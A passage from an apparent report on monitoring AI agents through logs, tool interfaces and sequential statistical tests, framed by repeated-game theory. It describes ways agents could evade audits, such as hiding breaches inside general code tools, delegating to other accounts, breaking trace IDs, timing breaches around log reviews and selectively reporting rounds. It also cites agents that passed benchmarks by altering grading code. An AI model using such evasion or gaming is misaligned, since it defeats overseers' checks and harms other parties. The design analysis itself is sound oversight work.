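Kandori's theorem covers only pure strategies, those in which players don't randomise. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the opposite result. As the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands and approaches full efficiency. Randomisation makes such results possible because it gives each player private information. Everyone can work out from the record what a pure strategy told a player to do, but when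 a player randomises, only that player knows what it did. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) finds that players can sometimes make better use of a public signal when they also condition on their own past actions.

In a variant of the quota game, even a coarse record can sustain cooperation. Suppose two agents share the service, the log shows "slow" only when both exceed the quota, and neither learns its payoff in time to act on it. If both always kept to the quota, a single breach would be undetectable, so each would breach. Instead, each agent can exceed the quota at random in a small share of rounds, and both can stop cooperating for good after the first "slow" entry. Breaching is then risky because the other agent may be exceeding the quota in the same round. At δ = 0.99, a share of about 1% makes each agent indifferent between breaching and complying. The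 average payoff is then about 2.97, compared with 2.75 for the best symmetric scheme using the noisy record, which reacts to single breaches.

Like other schemes that rely on randomising, this one is fragile, because a small error in estimating δ makes it fail. A designer would be unwise to make a log less precise in order to use this scheme. But it does show that whether a deviation can be detected depends on what the other agents are doing, so an audit of a log should also consider cases in which other agents deviate.

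### When entries arrive late

Now suppose the record is exact but arrives L rounds late. The agents again play grim trigger and learn of breaches only from the record. With L = 0, the other agent sees a breach in time to punish it in the next round, as in the original game. With L = 9, the punishment starts in the tenth round after the breach.

An agent that has breached once has no reason to stop, since the punishment is coming anyway. It therefore exceeds the quota for L + 1 rounds, gaining g in each, and loses ℓ in every round after that. Measured as an average per round, the first L + 1 rounds have a combined weight of 1 − δ^(L+1), and everything after them has a weight of δ^(L+1). Breaching doesn't pay if g(1 − δ^(L+1)) ≤ ℓδ^(L+1), which rearranges to

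**δ^(L+1) ≥ g/(g + ℓ).**

This is the original threshold with δ^(L+1) in place of δ, as if each round lasted L + 1 times as long. In the quota game, the right-hand side is 1/2.

| Delay L in rounds | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.933 |
| 99 | 0.993 |

Most of the damage comes from the repeated breaches. If an agent could breach only once, a delay of nine rounds would require a δ of only about 0.84.

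The effect of a delayed response depends on how much weight the agent gives to the time after the response begins. Suppose an agent acts once a second and staff read the log once a day. An agent that starts defecting just after a reading has 86,400 rounds before the next one, and the condition requires a δ of about 0.999992 per second. If the relevant δ belongs to the firm behind the agent, this is easy to meet, because hardly any firm discounts tomorrow by half. But an instance that shuts down within the hour gives the next day's reading no weight, unless the punishment falls on something that outlasts the instance, such as its operator's account.

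Random spot checks can deter breaches better than a complete review that comes late. If the service checks each round with probability 0.1 and reports what it finds at once, with no false alarms, an agent that keeps breaching continues for ten rounds on average before it is reported. It would last just as long under an exact log with a nine-round delay. But the spot checks deter breaches at any δ above about 0.91, while the delayed log needs 0.933, because an agent facing spot checks might lose the benefits of future cooperation after its first breach.

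Agents can handle delay and noise together without a new kind of strategy. With a delay of nine rounds, they could treat the rounds as ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on forming one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on forming another, and so forth. The entry from each game's previous round then arrives before its next round. Any scheme that works without delay at a discount factor of δ¹⁰ therefore works within each game.

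### Releasing noisy entries in batches

When the record is noisy, some delay in reporting it can help cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate, which corresponds to raising δ, shortening the period for which a player has to stick to one action, and shortening the lag before accumulated information is reported. Under perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always improves the possibilities for cooperation, but once the interest rate is low, shorter periods and faster reporting always reduce them.

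The quota game with two agents and one noisy entry per round shows why. Let q = 0.9 and p = 0.1 as before, but suppose the service publishes its entries two at a time, after every second round. The agents punish only if both entries show a breach. If neither agent exceeded the quota, they punish with probability p² = 0.01. If one of them exceeded it in one of the two rounds, the probability is qp = 0.09. A breach makes punishment nine times as likely, just as with a single entry, but one threat of punishment now covers both rounds.

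To deter a breach in any given round, the agents have to accept a certain expected cost from false alarms. With entries after every round, they bear that cost every round. With batches of two, they bear it once per batch. The best average for this scheme is

v = 3 − [gp/(q − p)]/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.95, this gives about 2.87 instead of 2.75. The agents can reach this value by using a random draw to end cooperation permanently with probability 0.74 after a batch with two breach entries. Breaching in both rounds doesn't benefit an agent either, since it raises the probability of such a batch to 0.81.

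The gain is larger when the record is poor. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, agents that treat each other alike can't sustain any cooperation if entries are published after every round, but they can average about 1.99 at δ = 0.98 if the same entries are published in pairs.

These gains depend on the agents not learning the entries early. If an agent finds out that the first entry in a pair was clean, it knows that the batch can no longer trigger a punishment, and it can exceed the quota in the second round without risk. Agents would learn this if they noticed for themselves how slow the service was. Longer batches also require much more patience. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, punishing only when all five entries in a batch show a breach would raise the average to about 2.95. But if nobody breaches, this happens only once in 100,000 batches, and it remains very rare even after one breach, so the threat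 deters only agents with a δ above 0.9999. Requiring fewer than five breach entries would take less patience but punish innocent agents more often.

Delaying an exact record has no benefit, and the delay formula gives the size of the loss. When the record is noisy, the best interval depends on how patient the agents are and whether the entries are their only source of information.

### Many agents behind one signal

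In large groups, a record that doesn't identify individuals becomes almost useless for deterring defection. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) measures how little such a record reveals about any one player, using differential privacy, a concept from data protection. A record is (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one player's action, with everyone else's held fixed, can't raise the probability of any set of entries by more than a factor of e^ε plus an amount γ. Small values of ε and γ protect a person's data in a database, and in a repeated game they protect a defector in the same way, because the other players can learn little from the record about what any one player did.

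With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that in every round of a public equilibrium, no player could gain more than

**η = [δ/(1 − δ)] × (ε + γ)**

by changing its current action. The argument takes only a few steps. A breach can be deterred only by a worse future. The future is worth at most 1, and one player's action shifts the probabilities of the entries by at most about ε + γ, so a breach can lower the expected future by no more than that. The future has weight δ and the current round weight 1 − δ, which gives the formula. When η is close to zero, each round looks almost like a game played only once. If each agent sees a private signal of its own, a similar theorem holds, except that the agents' choices in a round may be correlated through their signals.

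Suppose the service picks k of its n customers at random each round and publishes exactly what they did. This record is (0, k/n)-differentially private. In the quota game, payoffs run from 0 to 5 and a breach gains 2, or 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. At δ = 0.9, the agents can all keep to the quota only if 9k/n is at least 0.4, so the service has to check at least 4.4% of them, whatever strategies they use. If an agent caught breaching gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, the service has to check about 11%.

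Pai and colleagues show that ε and γ shrink in many settings as groups grow. If the log is a histogram of everyone's actions with a fixed amount of random noise, η falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Later analysis of the log cannot undo this, because processing a differentially private record never makes it less private. But the privacy loss from separate records adds up, so a service that publishes many vague statistics may reveal more about each customer than any one of them does. The theorem also rules out some harmful arrangements. Pai and colleagues find that collusion may be impossible in a market with many firms that see only a noisy price, which is a reason to publish totals where restraint among the agents would hurt their customers.

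Group size matters only because individual behaviour is noisy. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a one-bit log that shows a breach if anyone defects. When agents never act by mistake, this log can support cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes the entry. But if each of a thousand agents accidentally exceeds its quota in 1% of rounds, the log shows a breach in all but about one round in 23,000, so one agent's deliberate defection almost never changes the entry. The record therefore has to contain more information as the group grows.

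Records that follow each agent separately, such as the ratings on eBay and Airbnb, grow in this way automatically. Where recording everyone is impractical, random audits are close to the best use of a limited amount of information. An overseer faces a similar limit even outside a repeated game. *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) reports that a manager who can extract only a fixed amount of information about noisy subordinates, and can give only bounded rewards, can motivate a number of them roughly proportional to that amount.

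Collective punishment works far less well. In a large group, the best shared threat is to punish everyone if the number of good outcomes falls below some threshold. One agent's action rarely decides whether the group meets that threshold. If the threshold is low enough to make false alarms very rare, a single breach is even less likely to trigger the punishment, so only an enormous punishment could deter it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the patience agents need grows exponentially with the size of the group, so in practice the threat fails.

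Their example of a large cartel that does hold together is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned body with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales, and a producer who breaks the rules can face searches, fines, the impounding of its syrup and eventually the loss of its farm. Fear of starting a price war does not seem to hold its members back.

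## What fixed tool interfaces and standard logs make visible

An AI agent acts on other systems mostly through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with particular inputs, for example to fetch rows from a database. These calls leave a trail, much as a maple syrup producer's sales leave one that its federation can check. Whether the trail reveals a defection depends on how precisely the inputs describe the action and on who keeps the log.

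### The path of one tool call

Suppose a firm's agent gets data from the shared service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models use outside tools. The service offers a tool named `get_rows`, which takes a table, a date range and a maximum number of rows.

The language model starts by writing the tool's name and its inputs, or arguments. At this point only the firm can record anything. It can keep the prompt, the call exactly as the model wrote it, and the model's reasoning if the model's provider makes that available. The firm's software, called the client in MCP, then turns the call into a request with an ID. The client can check the request against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. If the schema requires a whole number of rows, a call for "as many as possible" fails the check. The client can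 also ask a person for approval.

The request may next pass through a gateway, a program that decides which accounts may use which tools. Either side can run one. Since the July 2026 version, MCP requests sent over the web must include the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the message body. Gateways can therefore authorise and meter calls without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can also log the calls it rejects, which never reach the service.

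The service checks the arguments and runs the tool, so it is best placed to record what the call did, such as how many rows it returned and how long the database worked on it. When the result arrives, the client can store what the model received. The firm and the service then each have a record of the same call, and because their interests differ, a mismatch is worth investigating. The service's other customers have neither record, so to monitor their peers they usually rely on whatever extract the service publishes.

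Whoever stores a log entry can often change or delete it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change.

### What a fixed interface adds

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server must list its tools on request. The list may vary with the requesting account's permissions, but not with the connection, so two agents with the same permissions have the same tools at any given time. An auditor can use the list to work out in advance which tool-call arguments would breach the arrangement.

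Entries from a fixed tool also have the same fields whichever agent made the call, so a simple program can count and compare them. The program can check a rule before an action as well as after it. If the schema allows at most 100 rows per request, a request for ten thousand fails, and the service can log the attempt. The agent gains nothing from that breach, so it doesn't matter how patient the agent is or how soon anyone reads the log. A rate limit does the same for the number of requests. But the service's operator may not want to enforce the agents' quota, especially if it charges by the request. The agents then have to rely on the log and on one another to enforce it.

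Each call can also carry a credential, such as an access token, that ties it to an account rather than to a particular agent. If a firm runs a thousand instances on one token, the log shows them as a single customer. MCP requests have a field for the client program's name and version, but the client fills it in itself.

A tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Servers may change their list of tools, and the code behind a name can change even when the list does not. A log entry from March showing a call to `get_rows` is hard to interpret in October unless the log identifies the version of the tool that ran. Tools can come with annotations that describe their behaviour, but MCP requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

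### What current standards require

MCP's rules for tools do not require anyone to record tool calls. The guidance for businesses using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to one another, recommends keeping records but does not require it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracing a request through several programs, defines a format for records.

| Standard | Binding | Recommended or optional |
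|---|---|---|
| MCP, version of 28 July 2026 | Servers check arguments, control access and limit call rates; web requests name the tool in a header | Clients log tool use for audit; clients state their name and version; requests carry trace IDs |
| A2A guidance, written before version 1.0 | Servers authenticate every request | Tracing across agents; detailed logs with task IDs; audit trails for significant events |
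| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | No duty to record anything | Common labels for the model calls and tool calls that a developer chooses to record |

The July version of MCP also changed how log entries can be linked. One of its major changes was to remove sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so requests that could previously share a session ID are now independent. A service that needs to connect several calls, for example to follow one order, issues an identifier that the agent passes back as an argument, so the link is visible in the calls. The same version deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. OpenTelemetry is the suggested replacement for web-based servers. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

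OpenTelemetry records each step in handling a request as a span, with a start, an end and some details. Spans from the same request share a trace ID, which each program passes to the next, so an engineer can later put the steps in order. MCP now documents where a request should carry this ID. If every party uses it, an engineer can match the firm's record of what the model wrote with the service's record of what the database did, without guesswork.

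Version 1.0 of A2A froze on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), reports that more than 150 organisations back it. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a task and receives updates on the task's state, followed by the result. A2A describes agents as typically "opaque", meaning that they do not share their memory or tools with one another. The calling agent can therefore log its request and what it received, but not the tool calls in between. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an add-on that supplies a structured log of the steps an agent took, but the add-on is separate from the main protocol, so a client cannot assume that an agent supports it.

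Neither protocol is enough to establish who an agent is. An A2A card can carry a digital signature. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. This protects against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where tasks are sent. But the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, and A2A has no standard registry for looking up agents. Even a trustworthy key does not show which of an operator's running instances did the work.

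### The same breach through two tools

In the earlier example, where each agent may send 100 requests per round, one agent uses `get_rows`. Another uses `run_code`, a general tool whose only argument is the text of a program, which the service runs next to the database. Each tool's log stores the arguments of every call.

| Defection | Log of `get_rows` | Log of `run_code` |
|---|---|---|
| 150 requests instead of 100 | 150 entries under one account | One entry, with a program that contains a loop |
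| Ten thousand rows per request instead of ten | The number in the row argument, or a refused call | A number in the program, or one that the program works out as it runs |
| Running a saved report rewritten to search the whole database | No such call, because the tool does not run saved reports | A program that runs the report under its usual name |
| Resale of the data | Nothing | Nothing, unless the program itself sends the data out and the log covers network traffic |

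If the log of `run_code` recorded only the time and the tool's name, an agent that complied and an agent that sent 150 requests could each produce one entry per round. The breach would then be undetectable in the sense defined earlier. Keeping the program's text helps only to the extent that a reviewer can work out what the program did. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of all breaches and wrongly flags a quarter of compliant programs, and the service publishes the reviewer's judgement as a single entry, either clean or breach. This is the record with q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, under which grim trigger fails however patient the agents are.

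Shells, through which an agent types commands to an operating system, have the same weakness, since one command can start a script with thousands of steps. Browsers have it too, because a logged click at a given point on the screen could have closed a window or confirmed an order, depending on the open page.

A general tool is easier to monitor if every program reaches the database through a checked interface like `get_rows`. The database can then count the 150 queries itself and link them to the `run_code` entry that caused them, while the agent keeps its flexibility. The service can record actions this way only when they take effect inside systems it controls.

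Narrow tools lose some of their advantage if an argument accepts free text. MCP's documentation describes a tool that runs database queries and takes two arguments, a region and a query. The schema requires only that the query be text, so it accepts a request for ten rows or for the whole table. In the example, the client copies the region, but not the query, into a header, so a gateway that reads only headers would show where the query ran but not what data it requested.

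Large files can create a similar gap. A draft MCP extension for file transfers lets a client send the tool a file's name, type and size while the contents go straight to storage. Two different files that match on all three could then leave the same description in the log. The call may also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and a tool can require one. If the hash is logged, an auditor who later obtains a file can check whether it is the one the agent sent.

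Even the exact entries of `get_rows` can cause false alarms. When a connection breaks before the result arrives, MCP requires the client to resend the request under a new ID, and the service may log both attempts. Suppose this happens to one request in a thousand. An agent that uses its full quota of 100 then has a 9.5% chance of at least one duplicate, so a rule that treats the 101st entry as a breach has a false-alarm probability p of almost 0.1. Grim trigger lost nearly half of the gain from cooperation at that rate and δ = 0.9. Tolerating one extra entry lowers p to about 0.5%, but lets an agent make one extra request unnoticed. It would be better for the agent to include its own order number in the arguments and reuse it when it repeats a request, so that the service can recognise the duplicate. The service would still have to check that the two requests were identical, or an agent could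 reuse one number for many different requests.

### When one agent hands work to another

If a service limits each account to 100 requests, an agent that needs 150 can ask a second agent, with its own account, to make the other 50. The service's log shows two customers, each within its quota. The first agent's log shows a delegated task and its result. Someone has to join the two logs to discover that all 150 requests served a single purpose.

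A shared trace ID would make it easy to follow a request from one agent to another, but only if the first agent passes it on and the second agent uses it. Engineers built tracing for developers who want to find faults in their programs. An operator with something to hide can start a new trace at the hand-over, and the request would look normal to the service. Even honest operators often end up with broken traces. Ghumare notes that one request can now pass from one agent to another, which then calls MCP servers through a gateway, and that each of these layers has separate instrumentation. He advises labelling spans with A2A's task and context IDs from the start.

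In A2A, an agent can pause a task when it reaches a step that needs a credential or a person's approval, and state what it needs. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request up the chain. Credentials should be sent outside this chain, because otherwise every agent along it could read them. A log of these pauses and the replies can show who approved a step, even if it does not show how the agent carried it out.

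*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats attribution as one of four governance practices that multi-agent systems make harder. It defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it, where a principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. Attribution for a single agent is a matter of keeping records, but when several agents are involved, investigators may have to reconstruct the causal chain afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure.

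The report classes identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls, because the measures that prevent or limit failures depend on them. Who can put them in place varies with the setting. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can decide what all of them log. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each depends on the agreement for access to the others' records. On the open internet, there may be no agreement and no party that could demand the logs. The data service's customers share a platform under agreed rules, so they could make it a condition of access that every request includes the ID of the task it serves, even when the task came from another agent.

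Long chains of delegation between firms were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. When one agent did pass work to another, it typically handed over the full context once, without a longer exchange. Coding agents were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents that work for different people in one organisation may also interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Neither agent calls the other, so the document's history may be the only record of what passed between them.

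### Recording the whole run

The service's log covers only what reaches the service, so a firm that wants to know why its agent exceeded the quota needs a record from inside the agent. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that produces three kinds of log and links them by shared trace IDs. The operational log lists the functions the agent's program ran, how long they took, and summaries of their inputs and results. The cognitive log holds the exchanges with the language model, including prompts, answers and any reasoning in the model's output. The contextual log records traffic with outside systems, including web addresses, database queries and the number of rows returned.

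Suppose the agent sends 100 requests for ten thousand rows each. The operational log shows 100 calls, which looks normal if the summaries leave out the row limit. The contextual log can show the million rows. The cognitive log may show whether the model misread the agreement or considered it and went ahead anyway, although a model's written reasoning does not fully explain how it reached its decision.

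AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of how much it captures or how much it slows an agent down. The package runs inside the agent's own program, which the operating firm controls, so the service's other customers would have to trust that firm's logs. If logging fails, the agent carries on and its actions can go unrecorded. This is sensible in a tool for finding faults, but a service that enforces a quota on agents should refuse any call it cannot log.

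The best evidence that such detail matters comes from agent testing. Most benchmarks report only whether an agent passed or failed each task, which is about as coarse as a clean-or-breach entry. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test advanced models. Some agents passed by copying a fix from a project's history or by altering the code that graded them. Others failed because a tool was missing or the grading was too strict. In customer service tasks, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

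Kirgis and colleagues then studied one benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the agents' capability by nearly 50% on a measure that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. The logs also revealed ways of failing that would matter in real use but were hidden by the scores. Two runs with the same outcome can therefore differ in ways that matter to someone relying on the agent. The agents were being tested and had no rivals to defect against, so the study does not show how often logs would expose a defection.

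The study also separates the parts of a log by what an evaluator can learn from them. A record of the agent's steps is enough to show what the agent can do, but to establish that it took an illegitimate shortcut, an evaluator also needs its instructions and constraints. Similarly, a list of 150 requests proves a breach only if the log also records the agent's quota at the time. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what justified it. If a tool falsely reported that the quota had risen to 200, the logged report would explain the extra requests but would not justify them.

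### Legal duties and the cost of keeping logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help to identify risks and allow the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

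An agent that only fetches data for a firm would probably not count as high-risk, so the quota would remain a matter for contracts. Even where Article 12 applies, it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. A provider of another system might comply with logs that work well for monitoring its own risks but contain little information about whether its agent kept an agreement with someone else's.

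The size of a log depends mostly on whether it keeps results. AgentTrace typically writes two events per call, so an agent making one call per second would produce about 32 gigabytes of logs over six months if each event took one kilobyte. Also keeping every result, at one megabyte each, would bring the total to about 16 terabytes for that single agent. Storing only the number of rows and a hash of each result would take a tiny fraction of that space and still show how much data the agent took, but no one could recover the data from the log later.

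Detailed logs also collect information the parties would rather not share. Prompts and arguments can contain customers' names, passwords or a firm's plans. MCP tells developers not to copy sensitive arguments into headers, where every intermediary could read them, and A2A advises against including unnecessarily sensitive information in exchanges between agents. For the data service, the sequence of tables a firm queries may reveal which market it plans to enter, and the other customers who want to check its usage may be its competitors. The service can show them each account's request and row counts but withhold the arguments. They can then respond to an agent that sends 150 requests, but they must rely on the service to find breaches that show only in the arguments.

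## Deciding from a log whether an agent defected

Even a complete and exact log may not show whether an agent kept to an agreement. Suppose the data service offers one fast slot per round. Two agents agree that each will claim it with probability one half in every round, so that nobody else can time requests around a fixed schedule, and that they will share it when both claim it. The log records who claimed the slot in each round, but not the probability with which they did so. Any judgment about defection therefore has to rest on the pattern of claims across rounds, and an agent that keeps the agreement will still claim the slot ten times out of ten in about one of every thousand ten-round runs.

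An agreement to take turns would avoid the problem, since one claim out of turn would prove a breach. But designers can't always remove chance from an agent's conduct. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent's need for the slot varies with its work. Capitaine and colleagues cite anti-doping as a case where people already judge by patterns. The Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's biological markers over time, and athletes face sanctions when the accumulated evidence makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

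When judging an agent from a log, convicting one that kept the agreement is a Type I error, and failing to catch one that broke it is a Type II error. The probabilities p and q described these errors for a single log entry, but here the errors are in the verdict on the whole history.

### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose one agent suspects that the other claims the slot in 80% of rounds instead of 50%. A claim is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the suspicion is right as if the other agent is honest, and a round without a claim is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. The evidence starts at 1. Each claim multiplies it by 1.6, each round without a claim multiplies it by 0.4, and the test indicates defection once the product reaches 20. Seven claims in a row bring the product to about 27. Eight claims in ten rounds bring it only to 6.9, and five in ten to 0.11.

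The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever convicting an honest agent at or below 1/20, or 5%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of product as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis under test (here, that the agent is honest). If the agent is honest, the bets are fair, because the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.6 half the time and by 0.4 the other half, which averages 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1/20 chance of ever holding 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%.

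The guarantee covers every round at once, so the agents may check the product as often as they like. An ordinary significance test does not allow this. If an overseer recalculated a 5% test after each round and stopped at the first significant result, it would eventually judge every honest agent a defector. Researchers often make this mistake. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

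The 5% limit is also cautious. In this example, an honest agent's actual chance of ever crossing the threshold is about 3.7%, because the product usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) says that a lower threshold can give the same protection if the arrangement will last a known number of rounds, but that protection may be lost if testing continues past the last round. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of this kind for often losing a good deal of power when the number of observations has a fixed maximum.

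### How long detection takes

If the agent really does claim 80% of the slots, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

per round. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so detection takes roughly 3/0.193, or 16 rounds. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can do better on average if it respects the same false-alarm limit, is certain to catch the breach eventually and has independent observations to work with. The test in the example averages about 17 rounds, again because of the jump past 20. Individual cases vary a lot. The test catches a fifth of such agents within seven rounds and more than half within 13, but about one in eight is still at large after 28.

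Small breaches take far longer to detect. For an agent that claims 52% of the slots, and gains very little per round, the same bound gives an average of more than 3,700 rounds.

If the log covers only half of the rounds, and the service picks them at random, each round yields half as much evidence on average. Detection then takes about 31 rounds by the formula, or 34 with the jump. This loss is tolerable because the gaps don't depend on what the agent did.

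The test fails if the agent chooses which half of the rounds to report. An agent that claims 80% of the slots can report every round in which it left the slot and three-eighths of the rounds in which it claimed it. Together these make up half of all rounds, and only 60% of them are claims. The product grows on average only when claims make up more than about 66% of the reported rounds, so the evidence against this agent tends to shrink. An agent that claims 75% of the slots can report every slot it left and a random third of its claims. Its record then looks exactly like an honest agent's, so more data of this kind would not help. The service therefore has to choose the rounds itself and keep the choice secret until the agents have acted.

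### From a verdict to a punishment

In Test-then-Punish, Capitaine and colleagues build a running test into a strategy for repeated games. Before play begins, the agents agree on a mixed policy for each agent, which assigns a probability to each of its possible actions. In every round, all the agents see the actions but not the probabilities used to choose them, and they test whether each agent's record fits its agreed policy. They keep to the agreement until a test rejects the fit, and then they all switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game, as under grim trigger.

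The agents don't need to guess the size of a breach in advance. The test estimates each action's probability from the agent's own past, as

(times the agent took the action + 1)/(rounds so far + number of possible actions).

It then multiplies the evidence by this estimate divided by the agreed probability. The evidence builds more slowly because the test has to learn the rate. After 20 rounds with 16 claims, the evidence stands at about 10, compared with 47 in the test aimed at 80%. After 25 rounds with 20 claims, it reaches 24, which is enough to convict. But this test can also catch an agent that claims 60% of the slots, which the test aimed at 80% would usually miss.

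Testing several agents requires a higher threshold, because each test could wrongly flag an agent as a defector. To keep the total risk at γ among N agents, the evidence against any one of them has to reach N/γ. With ten agents and a 5% limit, the threshold is 200. The average time needed to catch an agent that claims 80% then rises from 16 rounds to at least 27.

As with entries that arrive late, slower detection requires more patience. Let τ be the longest average time the test takes to catch any breach larger than a chosen size ε. The strategy then works if

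**δ^τ ≥ [best payoff − (1 − γ) × agreed payoff]/(best payoff − punishment payoff).**

With the quota game's payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a γ of 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.54. If τ is 17 rounds, δ must be at least 0.96, compared with 0.5 under perfect monitoring. If half of the rounds are missing at random, δ must be at least 0.98.

The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent might still gain up to ε + γ by deviating, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. This is partly because the agent can shift its probabilities by less than ε without much risk. The proven upper limit on detection time is also very loose. Its leading term alone is about 333 rounds for a breach as large as the one from 50% to 80%. The example shows that detection can be much faster, but a designer would have to simulate the test to find the actual time.

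### A running test or separate batches

Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions of the strategy. The running test uses all past evidence. The batch test divides the game into blocks of equal length and compares each action's frequency within a block with its agreed probability, starting over with each new block.

| | Running test | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| False punishment | Probability of at most γ over the whole game | Certain to happen eventually |
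| Deviations covered | Only those that use the same altered probabilities in every round | Any |
| Type of approximate equilibrium | Nash | Subgame-perfect, except after unlikely histories |

The running test's long memory protects honest agents, but a dishonest one can exploit it. Suppose an agent claims exactly 50 of the first 100 slots. The evidence against it falls to about 0.12, and the test then needs 38 claims in a row to convict it, compared with eight for a new agent. The guarantee therefore covers only stationary deviations, in which the agent plays the same wrong probabilities throughout. The equilibrium is also not subgame-perfect, because after a long run of good conduct the threat of punishment is too remote to deter a breach.

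The batch test gives no such credit for good conduct. For example, agents might check batches of 20 rounds and punish if one of them claims 16 or more slots, or four or fewer. An honest agent fails this test in 1.2% of batches, so the first false punishment comes after about 1,700 rounds on average. Capitaine and colleagues prove that a batch test of this kind must eventually lead to a false punishment. Patient agents lose little if it comes late enough, but they may still object to a permanent punishment that is certain to be imposed without cause.

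An agent that can count its claims will also take 15 slots in every batch and never face punishment. It can claim the first 15 and leave the last five, so that the benefit comes early. The batch test limits what an agent can gain this way but does not guarantee that the agent is caught. Tightening that limit requires very long batches. For two agents with two actions each, and an allowed gain of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the formula in *Test-then-Punish* gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds, or 13 days at one action per second. The agents' δ would have to be within six billionths of 1. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but its settings are impractical.

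The running test seems better where a wrongful conviction would be very harmful and the agents' policies rarely change. If an agent adapts to the test, the customers could start a new running test at intervals and give each one a share of the 5%. Past good conduct would then help the agent only against the older tests. The shares would have to keep shrinking for the total to stay at 5%, so later tests would be slower.

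### Other triggers for punishment

Statistical tests need a log of actions and an agreed probability for each action. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, have tried triggers that need different information.

| Trigger | What the agent must observe | What it must have beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of actions | Every action, or a random sample | Agreed probabilities | Slow for small breaches |
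| Any visible departure from the agreed policy | The situation and the partner's action | The exact agreed policy | Punishes harmless differences |
| Estimated gain from the departure | The situation and the partner's action | A model of how actions affect later payoffs | Expensive to compute |
| Own payoffs below expectation | Only its own payoffs | Typical payoffs with honest and dishonest partners | Slow when harm is rare |
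| Trained classifier | A sequence of situations | Labelled examples of cooperation and defection | Unfamiliar kinds of conduct |

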